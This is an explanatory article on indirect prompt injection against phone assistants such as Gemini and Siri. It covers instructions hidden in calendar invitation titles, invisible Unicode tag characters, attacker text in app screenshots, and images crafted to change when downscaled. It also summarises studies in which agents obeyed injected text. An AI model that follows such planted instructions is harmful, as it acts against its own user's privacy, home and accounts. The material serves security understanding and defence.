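# Indirect prompt injection through images and calendar invitations against AI assistants on phones

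## What is indirect prompt injection, and what can a phone assistant read and do?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which somebody places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user's. A phone assistant is the AI system that comes with a phone or with its maker's services, such as Gemini on Android or Siri on the iPhone. Suppose a woman asks hers what meetings she has this week. The assistant looks up her calendar and gets back a handful of events. One of them began as an invitation from a stranger, and instead of a title like "Budget review" it has a sentence ordering the assistant to do something else. She may not have noticed the event at all. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, got Google's assistant to act on titles of this kind in early 2025.

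A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one, is likely to come next. It writes whole answers by repeating this step. Its context is all the input it has when it answers: the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any data the assistant has fetched. A model on its own can only produce text, so developers give it tools, which are functions it can call to read the calendar, create an event, open a link or switch on a light. The model writes the function's name and the values to fill in, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes back into the context. An agent is a language model that works through a task by making one tool call after another. The stranger's event title therefore enters the context as the result of a tool call that the user set off.

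### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application by typing something that overrides the instructions its owner gave the model, perhaps to get a discount from a shop's chatbot or to make it print its hidden instructions. The owner bears the damage. An indirect injection comes from a third party, who may never have used the application, and the user is the victim. Nassi and colleagues draw this distinction, which matters in practice because an injected instruction (the text or picture that the attacker wants the assistant to obey) takes effect inside the victim's account with her permissions. These include access to her mail and, if she has connected them, the lights and windows of her home.

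Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a language model was also the one typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can instead leave instructions in web pages, documents or mail that the model is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one case, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser picked up instructions that were on a web page but invisible to human readers.

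Much of what they wrote about personal assistants was a forecast. They described an assistant that reads a malicious email, gathers personal data and emails it out. They also expected attackers to hide instructions in pictures once models could read them, and constructed an example of such a picture. Their evidence was qualitative demonstrations, and few people at the time had an assistant with that much access. Two years later, Nassi and colleagues worked with a product that had that access. They use the word "promptware" for text, image or audio prompts engineered to behave like malware.

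### Why a model can mistake data for an order

An ordinary calendar app does not have this problem, because it stores an event's title in a field for titles and its code simply displays whatever that field contains. Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs pasted that input into their own commands. Programmers learned to prevent this reliably by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

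Language models in ordinary use have no equivalent of that second channel. Write *s* for the maker's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for the retrieved data. The assistant's software joins all of them into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

from the whole sequence. Developers usually put markers between the parts, and they train their models to give the maker's and the user's words priority over text that came from elsewhere. But the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and training only makes some outputs more probable than others. At no point does a fixed rule strip *d* of its power to steer the answer. The model has learned to tell orders from data in the cases its training covered, and it carries no guarantee for a case that an attacker has designed to be confusing. Pictures do not escape the problem, since the system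 converts them into numerical form and places them in the same context as the text.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which is among the most serious kinds of flaw in computer security. The comparison is a little too strong for a model that ignores most injected instructions, but it identifies the right mechanism. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* described the same mechanism in Apple's assistant, where text from an email, a web page or a shared document can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions.

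A useful assistant has to let retrieved data shape what it does, so its maker can't simply tell the model to disregard anything in that data that resembles a request. When Google announced an agent for operating phone apps in May 2026, one of its examples was a student who has the agent read a course syllabus in Gmail and put the required books in a shopping cart, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*. The email determines what goes into the cart. The student wants the agent to follow the reading list but would not want it to follow a line in the same email about forwarding her other messages, even though somebody else wrote both.

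Apple's security engineers distinguish two ways that indirect prompt injection can affect apps that use agents. The distinction comes from *Secure your app*, a session at Apple's developer conference in June 2026, which Crosley quotes at length in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the details of an action the assistant was already going to take, such as which books it adds. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action the assistant takes. Data poisoning can be harder to notice because the user sees the assistant doing roughly what she asked.

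The session also included an example of how an attacker could use even a simple tool, a function that sets a timer and accepts an optional label. An injected instruction can make the assistant write the attacker's text into the label, and that text enters a fresh context when the user later asks for a list of her timers. The engineers called solving indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and advised developers to work out how exposed an app is and reduce the risk.

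### How Gemini was put together in early 2025

Nassi and colleagues, who work at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, give the most useful account of how a phone assistant passes data around. They describe Gemini from outside Google, as it stood in early 2025. A single language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, dealt with the user. This model, called the orchestrator, turned a request into a series of tasks and called specialised agents to carry them out. Each agent held the tools for one service, such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive or Google Home. Other agents fetched information from YouTube, Google Maps and Google Hotels. If the user wanted to meet a colleague, the orchestrator would call the Calendar agent, whose tools could find a free slot and schedule the invitation.

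Google restricted this arrangement so that only the orchestrator could start an agent, which meant the Calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent itself. Each agent also kept its context private and returned only its output to the orchestrator. This stops one agent from reading another's data. However, the output has to reach the orchestrator for the user to get an answer, and when she asks about her meetings, the output contains the event titles. The stranger's sentence therefore ends up in the context of the one model that can start all the other agents.

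What happens next depends partly on memory, and Gemini had two kinds. Short-term memory is the content of the current conversation, so a title the assistant has read is still in the context when the user types her next message, even if that message is unrelated to her calendar. Long-term memory holds facts the user has asked Gemini to keep, under the name "Saved Info", along with information from her files, emails and meetings. An injected instruction that gets into Saved Info can affect later conversations without the attacker sending anything more.

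Nassi and colleagues note that Gemini may have more tools on Android than on an iPhone or in a web browser. On Android, a Utilities agent could launch other apps, including Zoom and the web browser, because the operating system permits it. Those apps have their own permissions, such as camera access, that Gemini's built-in agents lacked. The same Google account could therefore be more exposed on one phone than on another.

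### What had changed by late 2026

More people now have Gemini as their phone's assistant, and it can do more. In September 2026 Google began moving the remaining Android phone users of the older Google Assistant to Gemini, a change it had first scheduled for 2025. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* that the switch appeared to be reaching phones widely by the end of that month.

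The bigger change is in how the assistant acts. The agent from the syllabus example belongs to Gemini Intelligence, which Google unveiled on 12 May 2026. Gulf News' *What is Google’s Gemini Intelligence?* (2026) describes a system that reads the screen, moves between apps and completes multi-step tasks. Under the 2025 design, Google's developers had to supply a tool for each thing Gemini could do. An agent that operates an app through its screen can in principle do whatever a person could do there, though Google has opened only certain apps to it. The assistant can now also take in text from the screen. In another of Google's examples, the user finds a travel brochure in a hotel and asks Gemini to find a similar tour on Expedia, so text printed by a stranger enters the assistant's context.

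Google has limited what the agent can do on its own. It starts only when the user tells it to, the user can stop it at any time, and it needs the user's confirmation before it buys anything. In February 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* published notices from a test version of the Google app that told users to supervise Gemini closely and avoid using the feature for tasks involving sensitive information. That advice is prudent, but it conflicts with the product's appeal, which is that users don't need to watch it. By November, the feature had spread from the new Pixel 11 to the previous year's Pixel 10 in more regions. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used it to shop for groceries, order food and arrange rides, and called the results imperfect but futuristic.

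It is unclear how much of the 2025 architecture remains in Gemini Intelligence. Gulf News noted that Google did not explain at the launch how it had built the system or which models run it. The account by Nassi and colleagues is still a good guide to the kind of path an injected instruction can take, but its details may be wrong for a phone bought today.

### Apple's division between phone and server

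Apple has split the work between the phone and its own servers from the start. In 2024, its first models were a language model with roughly 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained*. In June 2026, Apple announced a generation of five models. Two run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other, for the most capable hardware, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers. One makes and edits images, one handles general requests, and the largest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and agentic tool use.

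Apple built these models in collaboration with Google, but Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor any of the models Google deploys to its customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). An attack that works on Gemini may therefore fail on Siri, or vice versa, and only tests can show whether it does. Scientific American reported that, as of June 2026, no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

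The server models run on Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple says neither stores the user's data nor lets anyone else see it. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, where Apple keeps complete control of the software, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. These protections concern who can see the data while the assistant works on it. They do little against injection, because the injected instruction arrives inside mail or messages that the assistant has permission to read, and it travels with the request to whichever model handles it. However, a small model on the phone and a large one on a server could differ in how readily they follow such an instruction.

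The new assistant, Siri AI, relies on a "system orchestrator", which Scientific American describes as a layer that coordinates the flow of data between a searchable index of the user's content, the information on the screen and the tools that act inside apps. Apple (2026) says that the index and the tools work entirely on the device. Siri AI was due to reach English-speaking users with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Apple's launch plans left out iPhones in the European Union and all devices in China.

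### What the assistant can read and do

Each store or stream of data that an assistant can read is a connected source. With the owner's permission, and with differences between Gemini and Siri, an assistant of late 2026 can read:

- emails, calendar entries, contacts, photos and files in cloud storage
- text messages and, on the iPhone, content from other companies' apps whose developers have linked them to Apple's index
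- whatever is on the screen when the user asks for help
- pictures, including what the phone's camera is pointing at
- web pages
- the conversation so far and, in Gemini's case, saved facts about the user

Its tools let it:

- create, change and delete calendar events
- draft emails and messages, edit and share photos, and add to notes
- control lights, heating, locks and other connected devices in the home
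- open other apps and web addresses, most freely on Android
- fill in forms with personal details from connected apps
- fill a shopping cart, order food or book a ride, with the user's confirmation before a purchase

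## How does a calendar invitation carry instructions to the assistant?

To get a sentence into Gemini's context through somebody's calendar, an attacker needs her email address and a way to send her an invitation. Nassi and colleagues assumed little else about the attacker. If the victim is the woman who asks about her meetings, the invitation travels as it did in their experiments of early 2025:

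1. The attacker creates an event, adds her address to the guest list and writes the injected instruction in the field for the title.
2. Google emails her the invitation. Depending on her settings, it also puts the event on her calendar before she has answered.
3. The event sits there, and her calendar app displays the title as it would any other text.
4. Some time later she asks Gemini what is coming up. The orchestrator calls the Calendar agent, whose tool fetches the events for the period she asked about. The attacker's event is among them if its date falls within that period.
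5. The agent returns the titles to the orchestrator, which now has her question and the attacker's sentence in the same context when it composes its answer.

The user never opened a link or an attachment. Some of the invitation titles changed Gemini's answer to the user's question. Others contained instructions to wait for the user's next message before acting, so a window in the user's home opened only after the user typed a thank-you.

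On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair report that this worked in Gemini's web version, its Android and iPhone apps, and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The subject line of an email or the title of a shared Google document can carry an instruction in the same way, but the paper's demonstrations use calendar invitations.

Three things have to go right for the attacker. The event has to arrive, the user has to ask about it, and the model has to follow the title once it has read it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

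P(success) = P(event arrives) × P(user asks, once it has arrived) × P(model follows it, once it has read it)

The experiments don't provide the first two numbers, because Nassi and colleagues ran them only on their own accounts, where they controlled both the calendar and the questions. They do show that the attack can work from start to finish. How often it would work with a stranger's invitation depends a good deal on a setting that many people have never looked at.

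### When Google adds an event without an answer

Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings for handling invitations in Google Calendar. Under "From everyone", any invitation sent directly to the user's address goes onto her calendar at once. Under "Only if the sender is known", an invitation goes on at once only if the sender is in her contacts, belongs to her organisation or has dealt with her before, and she gets an email about the rest. Under "When I respond to the invitation in email", nothing appears until she replies.

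In July 2022, before Gemini existed, Google announced the known-sender option in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) to keep fake appointments out of people's calendars. The option now also determines whether a stranger can place text where an assistant will read it.

Earlier contact can turn a stranger into a known sender, whose later invitations Google adds to the calendar automatically. The user must have "interacted" with the sender, but Google does not define that word closely. Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* gives emails "sent to or from" a person as an example, which could mean that a single message from the attacker is enough. If Google requires a reply from the user, the attacker has to send a believable question first and wait for the answer. Either way, the extra work is small for an attacker targeting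 one person, though it would slow down an attacker who wanted to reach thousands.

Many of the attackers Nassi and colleagues consider wouldn't need this step. They include a spouse or boss who wants to know where the user is, a prying colleague, and a former friend who plans to burgle her home. These people are probably already in her contacts, so a filter against strangers wouldn't stop them. Nor would it stop an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account.

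The known-sender filter keeps a stranger's event off the calendar, but the invitation still arrives as an email, and Google's invitation emails normally include the event's title in the subject line. Instructions injected in the title can therefore still reach the assistant through email, and the user would trigger them by asking about her mail instead of her meetings.

Google also keeps invitations that the user has not yet answered. Its help page describes an option that lets people with access to the user's calendar see these pending events before they appear on it. Google does not state there whether Gemini's calendar tool also returns them. If it does, an event could reach the assistant without ever appearing on the calendar.

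### What is the default today?

Nassi and colleagues expect most users to have Google's default setting. Most people are not security experts and may not know that the setting carries any risk. Google also warns that choosing "Only if the sender is known" might reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and the researchers think this could discourage people from choosing it. The warning was still on Google's help page in April 2026. It seems a minor deterrent compared with inattention, since users have to open the settings before they can read it.

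The argument about human habits is sound, but it applies to a stranger's invitation only if the calendar accepts invitations from strangers by default. The evidence conflicts on whether it does.

In early 2023 Android Police reported that some users had seen a notice in the Calendar app about a new filter, on by default, that blocked invitations from people they had never communicated with. Chili Piper (2023), which sells scheduling software, told its customers that May that the new default applied to personal email addresses and should not affect business ones. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated on 1 September 2026, still describes the filter as Google's default. According to Calendly, an event from a first-time sender comes with a grey "Unknown sender" banner and stays off the calendar until the recipient confirms that she knows the sender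 and accepts.

Other sources describe the opposite. Techlicious, reporting on a scam advisory that Google issued in June 2026, says that Calendar adds invitations from strangers unless the user has changed the setting. The scammers in that advisory put fake subscription receipts on people's calendars, each with a phone number to call. Brown University's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (Oliveira, 2025) also called "From everyone" Google's default. Three months later, Brown's *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) announced that the university was moving all its users to the known-sender setting, because scammers were placing events on calendars in ways that bypassed its email filters. Mount Holyoke had made the same change on 1 December 2025.

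For accounts that an employer or university manages, administrators choose the default, and according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, users could override it. From 14 August 2026 Google also let administrators limit which of the three options their users may pick. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of Google's announcement, lists the new control's starting value as "From everyone". Unless an administrator has changed the settings, a stranger's invitation to a work account probably still goes straight onto the calendar.

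The default setting for personal accounts is less clear. An article on fast-feed points out that the new controls do not apply to them, because a personal account has no administrator. Chili Piper's distinction between personal and business addresses would reconcile most of the reports above, since the universities were describing managed accounts. The exception is Techlicious, which does not distinguish between account types. The two scheduling companies also have good reason to get this right, because their customers notice when meetings go missing. Many personal accounts probably now filter out unknown senders by default, while some do not, perhaps because Google introduced the change in stages or because their owners chose "From everyone" at some point.

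This uncertainty matters because Nassi and colleagues define their user as a private individual with a Gmail account, and the stricter default may well have applied to such users when they wrote. Their case is therefore weaker than it looks for a stranger who sends a single invitation with no earlier contact. It is much stronger for work accounts and for attackers the user already knows.

### How a title can pass for an order

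Once the Calendar agent has returned its list, the orchestrator has only the text and the markers in it to determine where the events end and the user's words begin. The event titles in the study exploited this by opening with words that imitated the end of the calendar data. Next came what looked like new instructions, addressed to Gemini, with text stating that the user had asked for whatever followed. The whole title belongs to the retrieved data *d*, but most of it is worded to resemble part of the user's request *u*.

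The attacker doesn't need to know the exact markers that Google's software uses, because a language model may treat text that looks enough like the end of a list as the actual end. The old attacks on databases, by contrast, failed if a single character was wrong. Nassi and colleagues rate the calendar attack as one that requires no knowledge of how Google built the assistant.

An attacker can word the same instruction in many ways, so a filter that blocks one known invitation title will miss a paraphrase of it. Nassi and colleagues therefore call their attacks polymorphic, a term for malware that changes its form while keeping its effect.

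Google allows only the orchestrator to start another agent, but this rule didn't prevent the attack because the invitation's title misled the orchestrator itself. Nassi and colleagues call this route delayed invocation.

### What the user sees and what the model reads

An event title that contains several sentences of instructions looks odd to anyone who reads it in full, but often nobody does, because a phone's calendar shows only the first few words of a long title. The tool gives the model the whole title. If the user notices the event and deletes it before she next asks Gemini about her schedule, the attack ends.

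An event's description hides instructions from the user better than its title does, because she sees the description only if she opens the event. But the assistant may not receive the description, since a tool that lists upcoming events has to return their titles to be useful but could leave out their descriptions. Gemini's tool evidently didn't always leave them out. *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026) reported on a later attack by the company Miggo Security that put its instructions in the description.

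An event can also reach the model without appearing on the user's screen. A calendar app tends to shorten a crowded day to a few entries and a button for the rest, and a user who asks about "this week" may be looking only at today. The model receives every event for the period she asked about, including those she would have to scroll or tap to see. This can happen in any calendar with enough events. According to one blog, phantomcorgi, the attackers in the Gemini study often hid their instructions behind a "Show more" button, but this second-hand account doesn't explain how they did it, so it is weak evidence for what happened in the experiments.

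### Text that the screen does not draw

A calendar event can contain text that the phone does not display, so even a user who reads every field can miss it. Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard that assigns those numbers, includes a block of "tag" characters numbered from E0000 to E007F in base 16, most of which correspond to ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. For example, a space is number 20, and its tag version is E0020. Most software does not display tag characters, but a program that passes the event's raw text to a language model includes them, and the model may interpret them as the ordinary characters they correspond to. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, after the old standard for those ordinary characters.

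In 2025, the security company FireTail tested Gemini with calendar invitations that contained invisible characters. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by its researcher vict0ni, describes an invitation that appeared on the calendar under the title "Meeting". When Gemini read the event to the invited user, it added that the meeting was optional, which the sender had written in invisible characters. The same method let the researcher replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's details in what Gemini read out. One hidden text named Barack Obama as the organiser. A user who checked the event in her calendar would have seen an ordinary entry.

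The invited user did not have to accept the invitation first. The examples suggest that Gemini will read an event the user has not accepted when it helps her with her calendar. They do not support Vict0ni's broader conclusion that receiving the event is enough for Gemini to process the hidden instructions.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Google classed it as social engineering, which means deceiving a person rather than exploiting a fault in the software. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reported that Google had no plans to fix the problem. The OECD's incident database recorded the refusal on 8 October in *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025).

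Google's answer has some basis. In these examples, Gemini gave the user false information about a meeting, which would harm her only if she acted on it, for instance by opening the link. None of the examples shows Gemini using a tool on the attacker's behalf. In Apple's engineers' terms, this is closer to data poisoning than to action poisoning. But the classification leaves out a difference from ordinary scams, in which the victim can examine the lie herself. Here she receives it only through her own assistant, and the source she would check it against looks clean. The hidden text in the Obama test also included an order to leave out one person's email address and mention another, so it was an attempt to direct the assistant as well as to misinform the user.

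Such characters would also be fairly easy to remove before the model sees them. Event titles have almost no legitimate use for them, apart from a few emoji such as the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. The refusal is therefore harder to understand than it would be for injection in plain words, which nobody knows how to filter out completely.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker writes English sentences in a calendar invitation and sends it from a laptop. This takes no expert knowledge, costly hardware or access to the model's inner workings. Nassi and colleagues were arguing against a belief they had met in the security industry that attacks on AI products require all three. On their website, they trace the belief to a decade of research on programs that classify images. Those researchers typically had full access to the program they were attacking and used banks of graphics processors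 to compute changes to a picture too small for people to notice.

To put this on a scale, the researchers adapted a method of risk assessment from the car industry. It scores six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and takes the average. Their ratings for the calendar attack translate into these scores:

| Factor | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 3 |
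| Expertise | Roughly that of a computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | Something the user does often | 2 |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The label means that the attack takes few resources and needs little from the victim. It does not estimate how many people will try it or succeed. None of the six factors accounts for the calendar's known-sender filter, so "any time" is too high a rating for a stranger whose invitation has to get past it.

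An attacker can reach more people with almost no extra effort by sending the same invitation to more addresses. Nassi and colleagues nevertheless describe the attacks as targeted, because the attacker chooses the victim and the outcome in advance. The method can be used either way, but a mass mailing has to get past the filter for unknown senders, and its sender doesn't know which recipients use Gemini or have anything worth controlling. A targeted attack suits someone like a former partner, who knows both things about the victim.

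### Half a click

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does nothing to set it off and "one-click" if the victim has to do one thing, typically opening a link or a file. Nassi and colleagues call theirs "1/2-click" because it falls between the two. They concede that it is strictly a one-click attack, since the victim has to ask the assistant about her meetings or emails. But they argue that the average user checks these several times a day, so the attacker can count on it happening and the attack is in effect zero-click.

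"One-click" describes the mechanism more accurately, because nothing happens until the user acts. Someone who never asks Gemini about her calendar is safe from this route, however many invitations she receives. The argument from daily habit is also incomplete. People do check their meetings several times a day, but many do so by glancing at the calendar app, which only displays the title. Their exposure depends on how often they ask the assistant, and the researchers give no figure for that. In the demonstrations with household devices, the user also had to send a second message, although "thanks" was enough.

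The label does capture a difference that "one-click" hides. The victim only asks her own assistant a routine question, which she has asked safely many times before. In a normal one-click attack, she would handle something that came from the attacker, and years of security training have taught people to hesitate before doing that. Caution about links would not help her here, and she has no reason to connect her question with an invitation that may have arrived days earlier.

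The choice makes a modest difference to the risk scores. If people only occasionally ask Gemini about their schedules, the score for user interaction falls from 2 to 1 and the average falls to 14/6, or about 2.3. The attack then drops from "very likely" to "likely". On the researchers' scale, that lowers the risk of a severe outcome from "very high" to "high" and leaves the risk of a moderate outcome unchanged.

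How close the attack comes to zero-click therefore varies between users. It is very close for someone who has Gemini read out the day's agenda every morning, and Google's transfer of its remaining Assistant users to Gemini has probably increased the number of people who do. If an assistant read the calendar unprompted to prepare a morning summary, the attack would require no action from the user.

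## How can an image carry instructions that a person does not notice?

A calendar title reaches the model as text, but a picture has to be converted first. The assistant's software typically cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A part of the model called the vision encoder then turns the squares into lists of numbers, the same form in which the model handles text tokens. If each square becomes one token, a 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 14-pixel squares gives 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens, which join the text in the model's context.

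Makers train their models to read writing in pictures, because a user who photographs a menu or a parking sign wants to know what it says. The model learns to connect a drawn word with the typed one, so a sentence in a picture can affect its answer much as a typed sentence would. A filter that looks only at incoming text misses the sentence, because the image file stores it as colour values. (Pictures can also carry private data out of an assistant, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.)

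### How pictures reach a phone assistant

A stranger's picture can get into the context by four routes:

- The user submits it herself, perhaps because a friend forwarded it or she found it on the web and wants to know what it shows.
- The assistant fetches it from her messages or photo library while answering a question.
- It is on the screen when she asks for help with what she is looking at, or when an agent takes a screenshot to decide where to tap next.
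- The phone's camera is pointing at it. The hotel brochure in Google's own example arrives this way.

In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported a successful attack on Google Assistant on an Android phone. The company doesn't say how the picture reached the Assistant, but the user most likely submitted it. Other teams have tested attacks through images on the screen against experimental agents, some of them on real phones, but not against the released versions of Gemini or Siri. None of the studies discussed below tested a picture in the photo library or in front of the camera.

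### Writing that anyone could read

An attacker can sometimes leave the text in plain view. A person who scrolls past a product review reads it as somebody's opinion, and may not be looking at the screen if an agent is doing the shopping. The agent has to infer from the pixels which words belong to the app and which a stranger wrote.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow an attacker's text in phone screenshots. They took 96 screenshots from ten phone apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, and used software to find the places where another user could have written something, such as a review, a comment or a profile. An image-editing model then redrew those places with the attacker's words in the app's own typeface, producing 1,111 altered screenshots. With each screenshot, the agent received a harmless goal, such as finding reviews that mention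 battery life, and had to choose one action, such as a tap or a swipe. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the action the attacker wanted.

Success rates ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini, with three other models in between. The attacker's aim mattered much more than the model. Text meant to make the agent wait or follow a link worked up to 88% of the time. Attempts to make it tap the wrong item, follow an account or grant a permission worked 17% to 26% of the time, and attempts to make it type something worked less often. Attacks succeeded most often on Amazon's screens, averaging 43%, compared with 20% on TikTok's. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how much of each screen is text from other users.

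These percentages are probably somewhat higher than the true rate of successful injection. The researchers did not run the same goals on the unaltered screenshots, so they cannot tell how often an agent would have tapped the wrong thing by mistake. They also looked at only one action each time, so they do not know whether the agent would have corrected itself a step later.

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 142 tasks for agents to carry out from start to finish in 13 real Android apps. The apps ran in emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. The injected instructions were in emails, text messages, web pages, social posts, stored files and calendar event descriptions. After each run, the researchers' software checked the state of the emulated phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. A language model judged the unclear cases.

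All six agents often followed the injected instructions. The one built on Gemini 3 Pro carried out at least part of the attack in 66.9% of the 130 runs in which it reached the injected text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47.5% of 120 runs, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for operating apps, in 40.4% of 89. Gemini 3 Pro is a Google model, but the researchers ran it in their own software, without whatever protections Google builds around its phone assistant. The totals combine text on the screen with text that tools returned, so they don't measure images alone. For every agent, instructions in tool results were the least successful kind.

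The rates are well above those in *MIRAGE*, and the design of the two studies may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues counted partial obedience and gave the agent many steps where it could go wrong. Guo and colleagues also discarded any text that read like an open command, because they wanted the injected text to pass for an ordinary comment.

Warning the agent in its standing instructions to distrust what it reads in apps cut the attack's success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the improvement came from runs in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to finish the user's task. The number of such runs rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

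Reading the screen as a picture is not always riskier than reading it as text. Android agents can also get a written description of the screen through accessibility features built for people who can't see the display well. *Not an A11y* (2026) tested MobileRun, an agent framework for Android, and found that attacks on the model Gemma 4 31B had high success rates, including 80% for instructions in notifications. Adding a screenshot lowered the rate in some configurations, possibly because a picture shows where text sits and what surrounds it.

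A screenshot can also contain legible text that the user cannot see. Screenshots are rectangular, but a modern phone's display has rounded corners and a camera cutout, so a screenshot can include pixels that the display never shows. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) exploited these areas, along with windows drawn on top of other apps, against five open-source agents on two real phones, a Google Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100. In these tests, the attacker already had an app of their own on the victim's phone, which is a much greater requirement than being able to send the victim an invitation.

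### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

A phone's camera takes pictures several thousand pixels wide. Bigger pictures require more tokens and computation, so the software around a model often shrinks them first, which is called downscaling. The user sees the large version while the model receives the small one, and an attacker can prepare a picture so that the two versions show different things.

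In this example, software has to turn a row of four pixels into one. Their brightness values are 0, 255, 255 and 255, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest method, copies only one of the pixels. If it copies the first, the result is black. Averaging gives (0 + 255 + 255 + 255) / 4, which is about 191, a light grey.

When software shrinks a picture by a factor of 4 in each direction, every block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes one pixel. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so 6.25% of the original pixels determine the whole result. To write black letters into the small picture, an attacker picks the blocks that will form the letters and blackens the one pixel in each that the software will copy. The other 15 pixels in each block stay unchanged, so a person looking at the full-size picture may see faint speckling,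 or nothing at all if the picture is busy.

Other methods use more of the block. Bilinear scaling blends the pixels closest to a sampling point, which in this example are the four in the middle of the block. Area averaging uses all sixteen. For a block that starts out white, the arithmetic is:

| Method | Pixels that count | Result if the attacker blackens one of them | Pixels to blacken for a fully black result |
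|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 of 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Bilinear, without extra smoothing | 4 of 16 | 191 | 4 |
| Area averaging | 16 of 16 | 239 | 16 |

Smoothing a picture before shrinking it weakens the attack because every pixel in the neighbourhood then contributes to the result, so a few altered ones can no longer control it. With area averaging, an attacker who wants a fully black letter in the smaller picture has to blacken the entire block in the original, where the user can see it too. Some risk remains, because a model might detect a faint contrast that a person might overlook, such as a patch with a brightness of 239 on a background of 255.

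The attack gets easier as the picture gets larger, because downscaling uses a smaller share of its pixels. When each side shrinks by a factor of 10, nearest-neighbour sampling uses 1 pixel in 100, and plain bilinear scaling uses 4.

### The work at Braunschweig

The image-scaling attack is older than today's assistants. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) dates its discovery to 2017 and credits Xiao and colleagues. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes the example in their 2019 paper, a picture of sheep that turned into a wolf when software shrank it. Xiao and colleagues had shown that the attack worked, but not why so many different scaling methods were vulnerable to it.

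Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, supplied the explanation at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Write *S* for the innocent picture, *T* for the small picture the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ for the changes he makes to *S*. He looks for the smallest changes that do the job:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes to keep the altered picture, *S* + Δ, close to the original. No pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from the target by more than a small amount ε, and every value in *S* + Δ must stay between 0 and 255. Scaling only takes weighted sums of pixels, so this is a standard problem that ordinary optimisation software can solve.

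Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to two features of scaling methods. Each method slides a window across the picture and computes a weighted average of the pixels inside it, with most of the weight near the centre. The window moves by a step equal to the scaling factor, and if the step is wider than the window, the method skips some pixels altogether. Sampling this sparsely can turn a fine pattern into a completely different coarse one. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. The attacker designs the fine pattern to produce the coarse one he wants.

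The attacker needs to know which scaling method the system uses and what size it shrinks pictures to, but nothing about the model that receives the shrunken picture. Common software libraries offer only a handful of methods, and he can work out both the method and the size by sending test pictures and studying the replies.

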